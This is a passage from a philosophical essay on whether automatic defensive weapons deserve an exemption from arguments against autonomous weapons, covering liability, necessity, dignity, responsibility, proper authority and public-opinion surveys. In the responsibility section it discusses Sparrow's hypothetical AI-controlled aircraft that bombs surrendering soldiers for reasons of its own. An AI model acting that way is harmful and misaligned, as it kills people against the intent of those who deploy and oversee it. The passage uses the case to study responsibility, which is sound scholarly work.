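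McMahan (2005), in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, argued that a person can be liable to defensive force without being at fault. Suppose a careful driver's well-kept car goes out of control through bad luck and is about to kill a pedestrian. The driver is liable because he chose to set a heavy machine moving and knew that this carried a tiny risk to others. If a villain pushes a man off a cliff and the man is about to crush someone below, the falling man is not liable, because he is not responsible for the danger.

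This account supports defensive weapons only against unjust threats, which are threats of harm to which the victim is not liable. When a navy invades a neighboring country, its sailors may well be liable to the neighbor's missiles, so an automatic gun on the invading ship protects them from a threat that is not unjust. A supporter can reply that the law of war gives soldiers on both sides the same right to fight, and that shooting down a missile kills nobody. That is a fair defense of the gun, but it relies on nobody being aboard the missile rather than on anyone's liability.

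The people aboard Iran Air Flight 655 had attacked no one, so they were not liable to be killed, however sincerely the Vincennes's crew believed otherwise. McMahan describes a similar mistake. An escaped murderer's twin brother knocks on a stranger's door to ask for a phone, and the resident, mistaking him for the murderer, lunges at him with a knife. Most people think the twin may kill the resident if that is his only way to survive, even if the resident's mistake was reasonable. Discussing another philosopher's theory of self-defense, McMahan sets out the view that a reasonable mistake can excuse killing an innocent person but cannot justify it.

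The example of the driver also counts against the owner of an automatic weapon. A crew that switches its gun to automatic starts a dangerous machine for its own protection, knowing that it might hit a stranger. If the gun fires at a harmless jet, the crew is in the driver's position and the pilot is in the pedestrian's. Crews therefore have a reason to accept some extra danger themselves, for example by waiting longer before they switch to automatic fire.

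### Necessity and speed

The argument from necessity is simpler. A crew may defend itself against a missile, and if only an automatic weapon can respond in time, the crew may use one. This argument supports a ship's gun much better than a sentry gun, as earlier cases showed.

Lack of time alone does not justify an automatic shot, though, because the shot can kill more people than it saves. Suppose that an approaching object is either an attacker that would kill 37 people, as the missiles that hit the USS *Stark* did, or something harmless with *H* people aboard, and that firing would certainly destroy it. If *p* is the probability of an attack, firing saves more innocent lives on average than it takes when 37*p* > *H*(1 − *p*), or equivalently when *p* > *H*/(37 + *H*). This calculation leaves out the attackers' deaths, on the assumption that they are liable to be killed.

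Many people think killing an innocent person is worse than failing to save one. In the last column of the table, killing counts as five times as bad, an arbitrary figure.

| If the object is harmless, it is | People aboard | Probability of attack needed, counting deaths equally | Probability needed if killing counts five times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friendly drone | 0 | Any | Any |
| A two-seat fighter | 2 | 5% | 21% |
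| A full airliner | 290 | 89% | 98% |

A crew can therefore fire at a probable drone on weak evidence but needs to be almost certain before firing at an object that might be an airliner. Having only five seconds makes evidence harder to gather but does not reduce how much the crew needs.

A different objection is that attackers can be short of time too. In *Killer robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow predicted that battles would keep getting faster until human operators became a disadvantage. He thought the pressures that lead militaries to build robots would also lead them to let the robots choose targets and decide when to fire. Suppose an automatic turret can detect, aim and fire in half a second. A drone attacking it may have to tell the turret from a decoy in less time than that. If remote pilots need a full second, the attacker can also truthfully say that no human is fast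 enough.

An aggressor may also need a fast autonomous drone to win. The best reply is that force is morally necessary only if nothing less harmful would prevent a wrong, and the aggressor could prevent the harm by not attacking. This reply applies to aggressors but not to a country trying to retake an occupied town, which has a just cause and may need autonomous weapons to get past the occupier's automatic defenses. Applied consistently, the argument would allow some autonomous attacks by the victim of an invasion and deny automatic defenses to the invader.

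A rule that both sides will follow cannot depend on who is in the right. It could instead allow automatic fire only when a person would not have time to decide, whatever the weapon's purpose. Interception would still benefit most, because attackers can usually choose when to strike and can select their targets beforehand.

### Dignity

Some critics object to autonomous weapons, even ones that never make mistakes, because a machine that doesn't understand what a death means treats the person it selects to kill as an object. In *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*, Lushenko (2025) recounts campaigners' warnings that such weapons reduce people "to data points." A victim also cannot appeal to an algorithm, whereas a soldier might hesitate or show mercy.

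Destroying a missile avoids the dignity objection because no one is aboard. Unlike the argument from liability, the dignity argument therefore gives a clear reason to treat a ship's gun differently from a sentry gun.

Opponents of the dignity argument say that "dignity" is vague, that a victim may not care whether a person or a machine fired, and that soldiers often kill without much reflection. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller adds that the machine does not really decide anything, because people determine in advance what kinds of target it will attack. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, reply that setting a weapon's parameters is different from deciding in the moment to kill someone, especially when nobody can know beforehand which targets the weapon will find. They have a point, since a crew that sets a minimum target speed for its gun has not decided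 to kill the two people in a particular jet.

That jet is a problem for the defensive exemption because a crewed aircraft is an object with people inside. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* defends autonomous weapons against the charge that they cannot tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. It counts tanks and jet fighters among the targets a weapon can identify by recognizing an object. Recognizing an object makes identification easier, but the pilot can still die because a machine selected the target.

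A supporter can answer that the weapon's users want to stop the aircraft and would be content if the pilot ejected, as the crews near the Gettysburg did, whereas a sentry gun's users want it to hit the person. The difference matters to people who think intending a death is worse than foreseeing one. But the same is true of an autonomous weapon that hunts tanks, whose users would be content if the crew climbed out first, so the answer justifies both attacks on tanks and defense against bombers, or neither. The dignity argument therefore supports an exemption for uncrewed targets more clearly than one for defense.

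Sparrow later argued, in *Robots and respect* (2016), that there is an ethical case for letting machines choose targets in some settings. His remaining objection was about respect for the people these machines kill.

### Responsibility

Sparrow's better-known argument, from 2007, is that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, particularly those of civilians. Otherwise, he says, we treat our enemies "like vermin," and their relatives cannot learn who killed them and why.

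He imagines an aircraft controlled by advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who are surrendering. The AI has reasons of its own, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow considers three candidates for blame:

1. The programmers built a machine to make its own choices, so they did not choose this attack.
2. The officer who sent the aircraft did not control its choice. Blaming the officer anyway means holding someone "entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control," in a passage that Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, quotes.
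3. The machine cannot be punished in any meaningful sense.

Sparrow concludes that no one can fairly be held responsible, so using such a weapon is wrong.

Existing air defenses are very different from the machine Sparrow imagined. He himself wrote that "fire and forget" weapons, which home in on a target after launch, raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. A ship's gun follows fixed rules about speed and heading and does not form goals. Its supporters can therefore argue that whoever switches it on can foresee what it will do and should answer for the results.

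This is a good argument for simple weapons with tight limits, but an attacking weapon such as Harpy can have fixed rules too. A defensive gun could lose its advantage if engineers gave it software that kept learning in service. Simplicity is not enough either. Sparrow thinks antipersonnel mines also fail his test because nobody takes responsibility for who dies, even though a pressure plate is very predictable. To foresee a weapon's effects, its users also have to know who might come near it and understand what their own commands will do. The Patriot officer whose order led to Lieutenant Nathan White's death in 2003 did not understand what that order would do.

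Some of Sparrow's critics would still find people to blame. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the chain of command solves the problem because it divides responsibility among many people. In White's case, the officer might answer for a careless order, senior commanders for a confusing procedure, and the Army for poor training. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* adds that a reliable weapon's failures are fairly predictable. If an anti-tank weapon tends to mistake construction vehicles for tanks, a commander who uses it near a building site knows the risk.

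These replies are convincing for today's weapons. They show that someone can be responsible for taking a risk even if no one chose the victim. But a military may still hold no one to account, and the United States disciplined nobody for Flight 655 or for White's death. Sparrow's demand that relatives receive an answer is therefore harder to meet in practice than his critics suggest, though it is also hard to meet for many mistakes people make without autonomous weapons.

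### Starting a war

The conditions for fighting a war justly differ from those for starting one, which include a just cause, proportionality, last resort and proper authority. Proper authority means that only a legitimate political body may take a country to war.

In *The Automation of Authority*, Phillips (2021) responds to Heather Roff's argument that autonomous weapons fail the test of proportionality even in a defensive war. Roff thinks an attack that destroys only machines is property damage and does not justify killing in return. She adds that using such weapons would make enemies angrier, make peace harder to reach and start an arms race. Phillips replies that an invaded country is defending its territory as well as its machines, that any one-sided advantage can cause resentment, and that governments would still have to treat war as a last resort. His first reply is the strongest.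 His confidence that democracies would closely oversee the weapons is less convincing, because the Pentagon has disclosed so little about its reviews.

Phillips himself objects to weapons that a government activates in peacetime and leaves to decide when to fight. He imagines a system that monitors hostile groups abroad, detects a real and imminent threat, and strikes before any official can respond. Even if every target is legitimate, he asks, "Who went to war here?"

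The government could answer that it authorized the system in advance. Phillips replies that proper authority includes the power to refuse. The society in whose name a war is fought must be able to veto it, and on the theory he uses, the people the war is meant to help must also be able to. Neither group can veto a war that a machine has already started. Phillips takes seriously the option of dropping the requirement of proper authority, because a competent machine might start fewer unjust wars than politicians do.

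His objection affects automatic defenses at a border in different ways. Suppose a country sets up three systems during a tense peace:

- The first destroys rockets after they cross the border. Its shots stop the immediate harm and hurt nobody on the other side, so the government still has time to decide whether to go to war.
- The second shoots down any military aircraft that crosses the border. If a pilot strays two kilometers off course and dies, the system may have started a war over a navigation error.
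- The third fires back at the place a rocket came from. If the neighbor has the same system and each takes 30 seconds to respond, they could exchange 20 salvos in ten minutes, before either cabinet has met.

A defender of the third system could say that human soldiers also return fire under standing orders, without asking parliament. But soldiers can notice that the first rocket was an accident, and their officers can order them to stop between salvos. An operator who can veto the automatic system could also recognize an accident and stop the firing, given enough time, but one operator's veto would not give society a choice.

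This is the best moral argument for treating defense differently, because what the shot is for matters in itself. Interception can give a government time to decide, which automatic retaliation takes away. But the argument applies to much less than the word "defense" usually covers, since governments would call all three systems defensive. It also assumes that the system has identified the target correctly.

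### Survey experiments on protection

Michael Horowitz tested whether Americans are more willing to accept autonomous weapons when told that the weapons would protect American troops. In his 2016 experiment, some people answered a question with no added context, while others first read that the weapons would protect troops. Some of the descriptions also presented the weapons as more effective than the alternatives. Without context, 48 percent opposed autonomous weapons, 38 percent supported them and 15 percent were unsure. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, Horowitz (2016) called public opposition "contextual."

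The political scientist Charli Carpenter criticized this design in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). She argued that Horowitz had led people toward support by mentioning the weapons' benefits without mentioning dangers such as civilian deaths. Horowitz replied that he was testing how firm the opposition was. Carpenter's own 2013 survey had already found that most Americans opposed the weapons, so he looked for conditions that might change their minds.

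Both were partly right. The experiment shows that opinions can change, but not where they would settle after a balanced debate. It also provides little evidence about defense itself. Asaro (2015), in *ICRAC second statement on Overarching Issues, 2015 CCW Expert Meeting*, objected that the questions behind results Horowitz had presented at the UN mixed people's wish to protect troops with their views on autonomy. Using machines for a raid also protects troops, so support for protecting them could extend to autonomous attack.

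*The Ethics and Governance of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015) reports an online poll of about 1,000 people from 54 countries by the Open Roboethics initiative, a Canadian-based think tank. Although 85 percent of respondents opposed using the weapons for offense, this does not show strong support for exempting defense, because it includes the 56 percent who opposed developing or using them at all. At most 18 percent chose "defense purposes only," and about 10 percent accepted both defense and offense. The poll was open to anyone, so it may not represent public opinion in any country.

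Later experiments suggest that accuracy matters a great deal. *Algorithmic Aversion* describes one from June 2022, in which 999 Americans read about a UN-backed force planning a drone strike on a suspected insurgent camp in Nigeria. They chose between a drone with a remote pilot and one that selected its own target. When participants had no information about errors, 7 percent chose the autonomous drone. When both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents, the odds of choosing the autonomous one doubled. When the piloted drone was modestly more likely to make that mistake, the odds rose another tenfold, which implies that roughly 60 percent chose the autonomous drone. A larger advantage in accuracy had no clear further effect.

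Telling people that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths made no significant difference, although in a separate survey 57 percent said legal accountability would be harder with an autonomous drone. There was only limited evidence that people who cared more about dignity were more opposed. Since the strike was an attack, many Americans will apparently accept an autonomous weapon for offense if they believe it makes fewer mistakes.

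In the largest of these surveys, *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. The most extreme, which the survey called a "defense system", finds and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention. It received the least support in every country, although its average rating fell below the midpoint of the seven-point scale only in Britain, at 3.89. People who objected to machines making life-and-death decisions were less likely to accept this system, but that objection was almost unrelated to support for the six uses taken together.

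Calling a weapon defensive therefore did not make it as acceptable as the other uses. The survey cannot show whether the word made the weapon any more acceptable, because nobody rated an otherwise identical system for attack. Support may have been much lower in the American experiment partly because people there had to choose between an autonomous drone and a piloted one, while Jungherr and colleagues asked respondents to rate each use separately.

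*Morally opposed* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026) used two American surveys to examine the reasons behind such answers. It found that moral conviction was common, but some people's views depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. More information about accuracy might change the minds of this second group, but probably not of people who object to machines killing anyone.

### What opinion can show about coherence

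Public opinion matters to law partly because of the Martens Clause, a treaty provision that appeals to "the dictates of the public conscience" where no specific rule applies. But widespread support would not make the defensive exemption coherent. People might approve of a defensive weapon because they picture it shooting down a missile, then disapprove of the same weapon when they picture it shooting down an airliner.

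A better survey experiment would vary the purpose, the type of target and the error rate separately to help identify what people are responding to. One person might read about a gun defending a base from missiles, another about the same gun firing at people, and a third about an equally accurate weapon attacking missiles on their launchers. If support changed with the target and the error rate but hardly with the purpose, people would mostly be using "defensive" as shorthand for a weapon that kills no one by mistake. If support still changed with the purpose, that would be evidence that people value defense for its own sake, though whether they are right to would remain a philosophical question.
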